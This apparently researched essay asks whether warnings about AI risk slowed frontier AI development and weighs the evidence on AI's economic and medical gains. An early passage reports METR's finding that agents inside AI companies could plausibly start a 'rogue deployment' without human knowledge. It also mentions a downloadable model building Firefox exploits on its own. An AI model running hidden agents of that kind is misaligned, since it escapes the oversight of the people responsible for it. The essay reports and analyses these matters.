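# Why Concerns About Risk Have Done Little to Slow AI Development

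## What would it mean to slow AI development, and has it happened?

Since 2023, many AI researchers, some public figures and several heads of AI companies have warned that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. Over the same period, the companies have built larger data centres, trained stronger models and brought them to market. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the leading model makers in September 2026 to coordinate a slowdown. Whether AI development has slowed depends on the measure. The world's supply of AI computing power is growing more slowly than in 2023, while the best models are improving faster than they were then.

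The companies at issue are frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. In the first stage, pretraining, a developer feeds a model enormous amounts of text and adjusts its internal numbers, or weights, until it predicts text well. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the developer rewards the model for good results to teach it to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant. Both stages use many thousands of specialised chips. Developers then use the same kinds of chips to run models for customers and to run agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Developers also use agents in their own research. If that goes far enough, AI systems would help to build more capable AI systems, which would then do the same, a process researchers call recursive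 self-improvement.

The main worries are loss of control, misuse and economic disruption. Loss of control means that AI systems pursue goals nobody chose for them and people can no longer correct or stop them. There is some early evidence that this could happen. METR, an independent group that tests AI models, gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents working inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge. Misuse means that people use AI to do harm. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which a model whose weights anyone can download built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each and without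 human input. Economic disruption would come from machines taking over work faster than people can find other work, with much of the income going to whoever owns the machines.

Explanations of why such worries have changed so little draw on a few ideas from economics and political science. One is the externality, a harm or benefit that falls on people other than those who make the decision. Someone who drives to work in a crowded city at rush hour adds a little delay and pollution for others without compensating them. Similarly, a developer that releases a risky model collects the revenue, while other people could suffer most of the damage from an accident.

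In a collective-action problem, each party gains by acting in a way that leaves them all worse off when everyone does it. If the front row at a concert stands up to see better, the rows behind have to stand too, and soon everyone is standing with no better view than before, which nobody can fix by sitting down alone. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers regulation towards its own interest and away from the public's. For instance, if taxi owners dominate the board that issues a town's taxi licences, they may keep licences scarce and fares high.

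### What the public statements asked for

The best-known request to slow down came in late March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. *Future of Life Institute Newsletter* (Akhil, 2023) described it as an open letter calling for a pause on training large models. A pause here means a temporary halt to training models above some level of capability or computing power. The letter, reproduced in *FLI open letter* (Stein-Perlman, 2023), set that level at GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two weeks earlier. The signers wanted every lab to stop training anything more powerful for at least six months.

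The letter's signers wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. Under their proposal, developers could keep refining their existing systems. More than 1,100 people had signed when Fortune (2023) covered the letter, among them Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Fortune also noted that the signers did not explain how anyone would verify a pause. No frontier developer announced a pause, and no government imposed one.

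Two months later a different organisation, the Center for AI Safety, published a one-sentence statement. Its text, given in the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This time the signers included the heads of two frontier developers, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, also signed. The statement committed none of them to any action, set no deadline or limit, and did not mention the speed of development. These omissions probably help to explain how Altman and Hassabis could sign it while their companies went on training models. They are also a reason not to count the statement as a failed attempt at a slowdown, since its purpose was to get people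 to agree that the risk was real.

The third statement, published in October 2025 and again organised by the Future of Life Institute, asked for more than either of the others. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that could outthink humans at nearly every cognitive task, until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". One signer stressed in Asia Times that, unlike in 2023, this was a call for a global ban with no expiry date. Early on, The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* counted more than 1,000 experts and public figures among the signers, including Hinton and Bengio. According to the Center for AI Safety, more than 50,000 people eventually signed, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and politicians from left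 and right. Its newsletter described the group as the broadest ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

No government has enacted that prohibition, but it is hard to say whether developers have defied it. The 2023 letter set a limit that anyone could in principle check, which was whether a model was stronger than GPT-4. There is no agreed test for superintelligence, so a company can keep training better models for years without anyone being able to say when it started developing superintelligence.

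### Spending and computing power

"Slowing AI" can mean slowing at least four things: the money and computing power going in, the training of new models, the growth of their capabilities, and their release to the public. A lot of argument about whether AI is slowing comes from people looking at different things among these four. The differences also matter to anyone who favours pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance without halting training, because limiting one of the four may leave the others free to speed up.

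Computing power is the easiest to count. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Josh You of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimated the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter. That total grew roughly sixfold in 2023. Since 2024 it has grown about 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months.

That is a real fall in growth, but buyers still take more than twice as much computing power each year as they did the year before. If they took 100 units in some quarter, they would take 600 in the same quarter a year later and 3,600 the year after that at the 2023 rate, compared with 250 and then 625 at the newer rate. These growth rates are for new chips, which add to the chips that data centres already hold. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* found that the whole installed stock has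 grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, an average that includes the surge of 2023. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that by May 2026 the stock equalled around 20 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common yardstick.

Raw computing power also understates what the newest chips can do. Running AI agents requires more of a chip than fast arithmetic, and recent chips have improved more at running agents than their headline speeds suggest. In November 2026, Li estimated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. The larger number is probably more relevant for a developer that wants thousands of agents working on its research.

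Individual data centres have also kept growing. The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. In June 2026, the group projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash coming in from their operations in the third quarter of the year (*AI data centers*). Companies that spend more than they take in have to draw on savings or raise money from lenders and investors, which they would be unlikely to do if the industry were slowing down.

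These numbers don't measure how much computing power goes into making AI more capable. Chips are also used to answer customers' questions, recommend videos and target advertisements. Epoch tentatively estimates that frontier developers had less than half of the world's AI computing power in May 2026. A developer could slow its research while rapidly buying more chips, or speed it up without adding any by moving chips over from serving customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* therefore proposes that developers publish how they divide their computing power, how much of their research is done by AI, and how well people oversee the AI agents.

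Even with such figures, someone has to decide what counts as capability work. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) tried to write a definition that a company could not dodge by relabelling its work. They were willing to make it too strict because they thought wrongly counting a harmless project would do less damage than missing a real one. The simplest rule they considered would count everything an AI company does. They looked for a narrower one so that companies could still use computing power for safety, and outsiders could still use the models and learn what the models can do.

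### Training new models

The 2023 letter called for a halt to training, but the public record of training is poor. Our World in Data, using Epoch's database, estimates that since 2010 developers have put about 4.3 times as much computation into training a notable model each year as they did the year before. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, has the highest estimate so far, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ calculations. But about half of the notable models have no estimate, and many of these are the newest models from leading companies. The data therefore supports the long-term trend well, but not its last couple of years, which are the years in dispute.

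Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He added that public estimates of Anthropic's training computation had typically been too high. If these figures are right, a developer can advance the frontier with perhaps a tenth of the computation that GPT-6 Astra is thought to have used.

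Kaplan's explanation is that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Algorithmic progress means any improvement that gets more out of the same chips, such as better training methods, cleaner data or more efficient model designs. Computing power still matters a great deal because researchers need it to run the experiments that lead to these improvements. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

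One measure of the improvement is pretraining loss, which Kaplan published for Anthropic after OpenAI had done so for its own models. Loss measures how poorly, on average, a model predicts each next piece of text. Researchers often convert it into perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss when they measure the loss in natural logarithms. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations. Lower loss is better, and it has fallen over time at both companies. However, pretraining loss doesn't reflect the effects of later reinforcement learning, so two models with the same loss can differ widely in what they can do.

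This is a problem for anyone hoping to slow AI by limiting big training runs. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) pointed out that many proposals for international agreements rely on monitoring large clusters of chips, and that smaller, unmonitored clusters might now be enough to train a dangerous model. A commenter replied that Anthropic had made its claim only about most of its 2026 models, so the strongest ones may have used more computation. That seems right, and it makes the problem less severe, but a rule that paused only training runs above 10²⁶ operations would still have let most of Anthropic's releases that year go ahead.

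For a while, companies stopped making their pretraining runs much larger, but this had little to do with warnings about risk. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that companies were short of computing capacity and had found cheaper ways to improve their models. The main one was using reinforcement learning to teach pretrained models to reason through problems at length, which for a time brought comparable gains at a tiny fraction of the cost. Defining slowing as "no larger pretraining runs" would therefore have counted those months as a slowdown, even though models were starting to improve faster.

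### Capability

The warnings are about what models can do, so growth in capabilities is the most important of the four measures. It is also the hardest to put on a scale, because an individual test can't show further progress once models reach the top score. Epoch AI therefore combines the results of many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scores below come from Epoch for models up to the end of 2025 and from Bogaart and colleagues for the two from 2026. Each model had the highest score to date when it was released.

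| Model | Developer | Released | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 132.3 |
| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | November 2025 | 154.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | September 2026 | 169 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | November 2026 | 174 |

The best score on Epoch's index rose by 6.5 points in the fourteen months from GPT-4 to Gemini 1.5 Pro, by nearly 18 in the next fourteen or so months, up to GPT-5, and by 24 in the fifteen months from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.2. The early scores are rough (Epoch's range for GPT-4 runs from about 115 to 133), Epoch changed its statistical method in November 2026, and a point on the index has no natural meaning. But these problems seem unlikely to have made a slowdown look like an acceleration. The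 change of method moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about a point on average. Epoch's own analysis, from before the 2026 models, found that growth sped up in April 2024, with the best score rising about 90% faster afterward. Growth in METR's separate measure, the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete, sped up by 40% in October 2024.

Claude Fable 5.2 was above even the faster trend, though Bogaart and colleagues warn that this is a single data point. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the capabilities that matter for AI research are improving fast and getting harder to measure.

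The best evidence on progress inside a company is METR's assessment of Anthropic in October 2026. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported its main finding, that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, even though its chief executive had just asked for a slower pace. Outsiders have to take this figure largely on METR's word. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because it could help other developers speed up. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible readings, and that researchers on both sides remained quite uncertain.

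The cause of the acceleration is in dispute as well, and the dispute matters, because it bears on what could slow things down. METR attributed about 80% of it to AI doing more of the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks that is too high. The argument uses a simple model in which progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45.

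Doubling labour alone, for example by giving every researcher a capable AI assistant, multiplies progress by 2^0.55, or about 1.46. Doubling both labour and computing power doubles progress. A company whose researchers suddenly produce more ideas has good reason to buy more computing power to test them, so some of the speed-up that appears to come from AI actually comes from the extra chips. With that correction, Tadepalli puts AI's share below half. Limits on research computing power would therefore slow progress more than METR's figure implies.

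In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist doubts that anything new happened at Anthropic. When Epoch's index is broken down by company, OpenAI's rate of improvement about doubles in 2024, when the company introduced models that reason at length, and Anthropic's does the same in late 2025. Anthropic may simply have reached the same technique later. The data for each company are sparse, and the writer offers this more as a puzzle than as a finding, but it is a fair challenge to the view that the 2026 figures show the start of runaway progress. On either reading, capabilities have grown faster since the warnings began.

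### Public release

Outsiders can see AI releases, and they tend to mistake them for the whole of development. In Epoch's table of scores to the end of 2025, no model beat GPT-4 until Claude 3 Opus at the end of February 2024, eleven and a half months after GPT-4's release. On paper, that is nearly double the six months that the signers of the pause letter had asked for. The pace then picked up, with new records on six dates in 2024 and six in 2025. Some of these beat the previous record by less than the margin of error, so the exact count deserves little weight. Still, eleven of the twelve belong to OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose chief executives had both signed the extinction statement. In the autumn of 2026, the record passed from GPT-6 Astra to Claude Fable 5.2 within about two months.

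A company can delay a model's release without slowing development. A finished model can spend months inside the company, writing code and running experiments for its successor, while the public sees nothing. This is why METR's access to internal models at four companies was valuable. When OpenAI shelved a model in the autumn of 2026 after it fell short in alignment tests, it slowed a release, but whether it also slowed development is a separate question. Delaying a release does protect people from misuse of that model, and it gives testers time. It offers much less protection against loss of control, because much of that danger may lie in what agents do inside the developer's own systems.

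### Why slower growth would not prove that warnings worked

Of the four measures, only sales of computing power show a clear fall in growth, and there are good explanations for it that have nothing to do with fear of catastrophe. 2023 was an unusual baseline because ChatGPT and GPT-4 had just set off a rush for chips, and Nvidia had a powerful new one, the H100, to sell. Sixfold growth was unlikely to last. Epoch AI finds some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia had not yet booked any sales of its next chip, Rubin, in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

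Cost and supply also limit AI development. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and demand for them continues to outstrip supply, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Sevilla estimated that demand for the output of AI models was growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. These shortages suggest that buyers would have taken more if they could. If caution were holding them back, one would expect unsold chips or half-empty data centres.

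For nearly a year after GPT-4, no better model was released. No developer had announced a halt, and in 2023 the computing power of the chips sold each quarter was growing roughly sixfold a year, much faster than it has grown since. But someone who looked only at the best released models in early 2024 could have wrongly concluded that the pause letter, which called for a halt at GPT-4, had worked. Developing a successor takes time, so a gap between models can occur whether developers are hesitating or working at full speed.

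Better data will not settle how the warnings affected the speed of AI development. Their effect is the difference between how fast AI has developed and how fast it would have developed without them, and people can observe the first speed, at least roughly, but not the second. There is also no unaffected group of companies to serve as a comparison, since every frontier developer read the same warnings and many employ people who signed the letters. Capabilities have grown faster since 2023, but they might have grown faster still without the safety testing and public scrutiny that the warnings encouraged. The warnings might also have sped up development. A claim that a technology could end the world is also a claim that it is extremely powerful, and investors or governments may have responded more to the power than to the danger.

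Warnings about risk did not slow AI development enough to show in these overall measurements of capability growth, and the one slowdown that does show has simpler causes. Learning more requires looking at particular decisions where a company or government had the chance to slow down and left some record of its reasons for going ahead.

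## How large are the economic and social gains expected from AI, and how good is the evidence?

Anyone who slows AI development gives up some of its benefits, or at least gets them later. Low forecasts of those benefits have AI making the economy less than 1% more productive in total over ten years. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* includes several much higher predictions from people in the industry. Amodei has suggested growth of 10 to 15% a year, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner 30% a year or more. An economy that grows by 2% a year doubles in 35 years, compared with about seven years at 10% and under three at 30%. So far, researchers have measured large gains in some individual tasks, especially writing code, but much smaller ones in finished products and in the economy as a whole.

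### From tasks to growth

Most of the lower forecasts start with tasks. Economists break jobs down into tasks, such as drafting a contract or checking an invoice, and estimate which of them AI can do and how much money it saves. To get from there to the whole economy, they use Hulten's theorem, a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. In its simplest form it says:

gain in productivity = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

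Productivity here means total factor productivity, or how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Making a task cheaper raises productivity in proportion to the task's share of total costs. If firms spend a tenth of their budgets on paperwork and new software makes paperwork 20% cheaper, they can produce the same output for 2% less.

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel prize in 2024, made the best-known calculation of this kind that year. It later appeared in a journal as Acemoglu (2025), *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. About 19.9% of tasks, by cost, were of a kind that AI could affect. Acemoglu assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for only 23% of these within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. On those tasks AI would save about 27% of the labour cost. Labour makes up a little over half of the total cost, so the overall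 saving is 14.4%. The last step is

0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066,

or 0.66% higher productivity after ten years, which is less than 0.07% a year.

The arithmetic is right, but the inputs are old. The 27% is an average from early experiments with writing and customer support. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, a different technology from the language models behind today's agents. The calculation should still include some test of profitability. *AI Economics* (2026), a blog post comparing estimates, gives the example of a paralegal who saves five minutes on a 20-minute draft but has to spend time setting up the tool and checking its work.

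Acemoglu thinks even 0.66% may be too high. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) explains that most of the evidence on savings comes from tasks that are fairly easy for AI, and that complex tasks that depend on context should be harder to automate. In June 2026, his estimate was still only about 0.55% over the next decade, according to Lichtenberg's *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (2026).

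### Larger answers from the same formula

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses almost the same formula and gets about 20% over ten years. It draws on an experiment with consulting, data analysis and management tasks, in which people with AI were 1.81 times as productive as people without it. Newer models cut the time per task by about 8% a year. If that continues for five years, tasks will take 0.92⁵, or 66%, of the time they take with current models, and people with AI will be about 2.75 times as productive as people without it. The table below replaces Acemoglu's inputs with these step by step.

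| Change | Calculation | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 4.6% × 14.4% | 0.66% |
| Count all the tasks AI could affect, profitable or not | 19.9% × 14.4% | 2.9% |
| Raise the labour saving from 27% to 64%, and labour's share of costs to 57% | 19.9% × 36.3% | 7.2% |
| Use the rise in output per worker in place of the fall in cost | 19.9% × 99.8% | 20% |

The last step is the most doubtful, and it adds nearly two-thirds of the total. Someone who is 2.75 times as productive does the same task in 36% of the time, which saves 64% of the labour. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* multiplies by the 175% rise in output per worker instead of by 64%, even though the cost of a task can't fall by more than 100%. The higher figure would make sense if people bought far more of the things AI made cheaper. If they want roughly the same mix of goods and services as before, the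 gain is closer to 7%, and Acemoglu's profitability test would cut that to under 2%.

Anthropic left the profitability test out of its January 2026 estimate for a different reason. It looked at work people were already doing with Claude and assumed they wouldn't use Claude if it weren't worth it. *AI Economics* reports that the resulting estimate was 1.8 extra percentage points of productivity growth a year, or 0.7 to 1.2 points after Anthropic allowed for failed tasks and new bottlenecks. The assumption is reasonable for people who pay for their own subscriptions, but weaker for employees whose managers have told them to use AI, as many managers now do.

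The investment bank Goldman Sachs forecast in March 2023 that AI would add 1.5 percentage points a year to growth, which adds up to about 16% over a decade. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) reports that the bank's baseline had AI replacing 7% of US employment and assisting another 63%. Much of the difference between this forecast and Acemoglu's therefore comes from assumptions about how widely firms would use AI.

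The expected gains also depend on when AI is adopted. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) kept Acemoglu's framework and added an adoption schedule based on how quickly earlier technologies had spread. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), it forecasts a gain of 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075. The 2035 figure is more than twice Acemoglu's estimate for the first decade, but it is still small.

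### When AI does the research as well

All of these forecasts treat AI as a way of making existing work cheaper. The explosive forecasts come from asking what happens if AI can replace workers altogether, including the researchers who invent new technology. A standard way to write an economy's output is

output = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3),

where K is capital, such as machines and buildings, L is labour, and A is the level of technology. Doubling the capital alone raises output by only 26%, because there are no extra people to use the new machines. But if AI can do what workers do, investors can buy more labour by buying chips. Doubling both K and L doubles output, and the extra output pays for still more chips and machines. If AI also does the research, then A rises too, so output more than doubles and the next doubling takes less time.

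In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue in detail that AI could cause explosive growth. They put the chance of this happening by 2100 at roughly even if AI that can broadly substitute for human labour arrives. They answer the objection that running a human-level AI might cost more than hiring a human by pointing to the price of computer hardware, which has been halving about every two and a half years. At that rate, if such AI takes 10 to 20 years to develop, the hardware will be 16 to 256 times cheaper by then. They also list things that could prevent explosive growth, including regulation, physical limits and failure to make AI systems do what people want.

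I think most economists would say a more serious objection is that economic growth is limited by whatever can't be sped up. Suppose AI does nine-tenths of a research project instantly, but the experiments that make up the other tenth take as long as before. The project becomes ten times faster, and better AI can't speed it up further unless it also speeds up the experiments. *Bridging Distant Ideas* cites work by the economist Charles Jones that makes this point about research. It also cites a 2026 model that produces runaway growth despite bottlenecks, provided that AI takes over new tasks fast enough. The disagreement is therefore about whether AI will remain unable to take over some slow tasks, and for how long.

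Jones also helped produce the scenarios that Anthropic published in September 2026. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the US economy up to 2030 under three assumptions about AI. In the modest scenario, AI does 4% of the economy's tasks by 2030 and GDP is 1.6% larger than it would be without AI, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). In the substantial scenario, AI does 12% of tasks and GDP is 8.3% larger. In the extreme scenario, GDP is growing by 15.4% a year by 2030 and unemployment reaches 11.9%. The economists gave no probabilities for these scenarios, and their model leaves out recessions and financial crises. The model is useful for seeing what follows from an assumption about AI, but it gives no reason to believe one assumption over another.

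For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 forecasters with excellent track records and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median forecast in every group was for annual GDP growth of about 2.5% in 2030, slightly above the usual official forecasts of around 2%.

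The survey also included a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The economists gave it a 14% chance. Even if it happened, they expected growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050, far below what the explosive models predict for roughly the same technology. Contrary to what Cunningham had argued, Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about long-run growth mainly because they disagreed about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive.

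If the survey is right, the rapid progress of 2026 won't settle the disagreement about growth. An economist who thinks that regulation, slow adoption and equipment shortages limit growth could keep the same forecast even after a model does work that takes an expert a month. The forecasts predate the strongest models, and some of those economists might now consider the rapid scenario more likely. But to expect 15% growth, they would also have to change their minds about the bottlenecks.

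### More code, but not much more software

People use AI most heavily in programming, which also leaves detailed records, so it is a good test of the bottleneck argument. In early studies, AI made programmers 21 to 56% faster in experiments on isolated tasks, but 19% slower in the largest field study of experienced open-source developers. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study that estimated the gain at 3.6% by the end of 2024, all of it among experienced programmers.

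Newer tools have done more. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed changes to a program) they merged each month. A colleague normally checks each pull request before merging it into the main version.

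The researchers compared developers' output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI hadn't changed. If an adopter's output rose by 30% while those colleagues' rose by 10%, the researchers would attribute roughly 20 percentage points of the increase to AI. This removes the effect of anything that happened to everyone, such as a busy season. It also avoids comparing keen programmers with reluctant ones, which matters because the early adopters had been far more productive than the rest even before they used AI.

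Developers produced about 12% more pull requests when they first started using AI, and about 50% more after longer use. Total output per developer had nearly doubled by the tenth month after the order. Longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the rise, and the extra changes were larger than before, so developers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. The share of changes the company later had to undo did not rise.

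Each reviewer had about twice as many changes to check as before. Automated reviewers took over much of the work, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The company was also unusually well suited to AI because it didn't limit developers' spending on AI tools. Developers chose when to start using AI, so the researchers are more confident in the direction of the effect than in its exact size, and they treat the results as an upper bound for the industry.

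A pull request is not yet something a customer can use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked work through to finished releases, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted AI with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. Using all three generations of AI tools raised the number of commits, or saved bundles of changes, by 180% and the number of projects a developer worked on by 50%, but raised the number of finished releases by only 30%.

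The researchers explain the drop with a model in which AI's output and human effort are hard to substitute for each other. The key number is the elasticity of substitution, which they estimate at 0.25 (zero would mean that neither can replace the other at all). In a simple version with just two stages, writing and checking, and equal weight on each,

output = (½ × writing⁻³ + ½ × checking⁻³)^(−1/3).

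Both stages start at 1, so output is also 1. Doubling the writing raises output by 21%, and making it unlimited raises output by only 26%, because people still have to check the code. If AI learned to check code reliably, that limit would go away. The company that He and colleagues studied is already starting to automate its reviews, but there isn't much evidence yet on whether the automated reviews are as good as human ones.

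It is also unclear whether anybody wants the extra software. Demirer and colleagues found that new apps had become more common on four large app marketplaces since mid-2025. But total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen on any of them, and a growing share of new apps found almost no users. These figures leave out the software that companies write for themselves, where much of the benefit could be. Even so, a count of commits or lines of code is a poor measure of AI's value to consumers.

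### Productivity and jobs across the economy

National statistics have so far been ambiguous. The US economy grew by 2.2% in 2025 while employment grew by only 0.1%, so output per worker rose. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, sees this as the start of a "harvest phase", in which years of investment in AI begin to pay off, but he said that several more periods of growth would be needed to confirm the trend (Fortune, 2026). The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an article from The Economist, notes that the gap between output growth and employment growth has been at least two percentage points in nearly a third of the years since 1950. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, also saw no effect in the aggregate data at first, but took a different view in March 2026 after a large upward revision.

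GDP is an awkward measure of the gains from AI because it counts building AI as well as using it. When a company builds a data centre, the construction adds to that year's GDP even if the data centre later makes no money. (Imported chips mostly don't add to GDP, since it counts only domestic production.) A spending boom can therefore raise growth before AI has made anyone more productive. But GDP also misses most of the value people get from free chatbots, and many growth forecasts leave that value out too.

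A shortage of white-collar jobs could also be a sign that AI is doing more of the work. In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US published a report on hiring in office work. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if growth had continued on its pre-pandemic path. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Most of the shortfall comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

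The report's researchers say AI may not explain the whole gap. Interest rates rose, and many companies stopped hiring after taking on far too many people during the pandemic. The size of the gap also depends on which years are used to set the trend. The 1.5 million figure uses growth from 2005 to 2019. Levanon's *Three Million Missing Jobs* uses 2015 to 2019 for a similar group of industries and gets about 3 million, but neither figure is a count of jobs that AI has taken.

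The evidence about young workers is somewhat better. Karger and colleagues cite a study by Brynjolfsson and two co-authors, which found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13%, relative to other workers, in the occupations most exposed to AI. A Danish study found a similar decline, but it was no larger at firms that had adopted AI. That counts against AI as the main cause, at least in Denmark, since firms that don't use AI shouldn't be cutting jobs because of it. They could still be hiring less because they expect to use it soon.

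Even if AI is the reason there are fewer jobs, the economy as a whole could gain while the people who don't get hired lose out. Karger and colleagues describe a model by Anton Korinek, one of the economists behind Anthropic's scenarios, in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year while wages collapse unless governments redistribute the income. A GDP forecast therefore doesn't show how many people would be better off.

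### Medicine, science and road safety

Many people in AI are attracted more by its potential social benefits than by money. Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), but also wrote there that AI "could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years", which means between 2031 and 2036. Amodei mentions losing a father to a disease that became curable a few years later. For anyone who is ill now, a delay of a few years could matter more than any growth forecast.

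Drugs from generative AI are a long way from fulfilling that forecast. The most advanced is rentosertib, a treatment for scarring of the lungs. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine announced in *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* that it had begun a Phase 3 trial of the drug, the large, late test that companies normally run before asking for approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well, so the drug may arrive in 2029 or 2030, and it treats only one disease. To cure most major diseases by 2036, researchers would need to find many more drugs very soon or test them much faster.

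AI does seem to be making the first of these easier. In November 2026, OpenAI showed in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design new proteins, which had usually been a job for specialised biology models. In the laboratory, proteins based on the designs showed signs of attaching to all five of the chosen targets. OpenAI put the success rate at 11%, according to UA.News in *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets*. That rate is useful for a laboratory that can test hundreds of designs, but binding to a target is an early step towards a medicine. Researchers still have to find out whether the protein is safe and helps patients.

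The same bottleneck appears in *AI in Science*, a survey of 637 British and American scientists by Codreanu and colleagues (2026). On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. But about 41% said their backlog of untested ideas had grown, and only about 25% said it had shrunk. The time savings are self-reported, and people often get such estimates wrong. Still, the growing backlog fits what happened at the software company, where AI sped up the first stage of the work and left people with more to check.

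Driverless cars have the strongest results of any of these. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million miles without a human driver. Its cars were in 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury than comparable human drivers would have been. Waymo did the analysis itself, and the comparison depends on matching the kinds of roads and places where its cars drive, but a mistake in it would have to be very large to remove the whole difference. In November 2026, Waymo also stopped its driverless freeway rides across the country after several cars drove into a closed construction zone.

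### Which of these gains does a slower frontier delay?

Slowing frontier AI development delays better general-purpose models. It need not affect specialised systems, and people keep the models they already have. The only gains at stake are therefore those that need models better than today's, and the main loss is that people wait longer for them.

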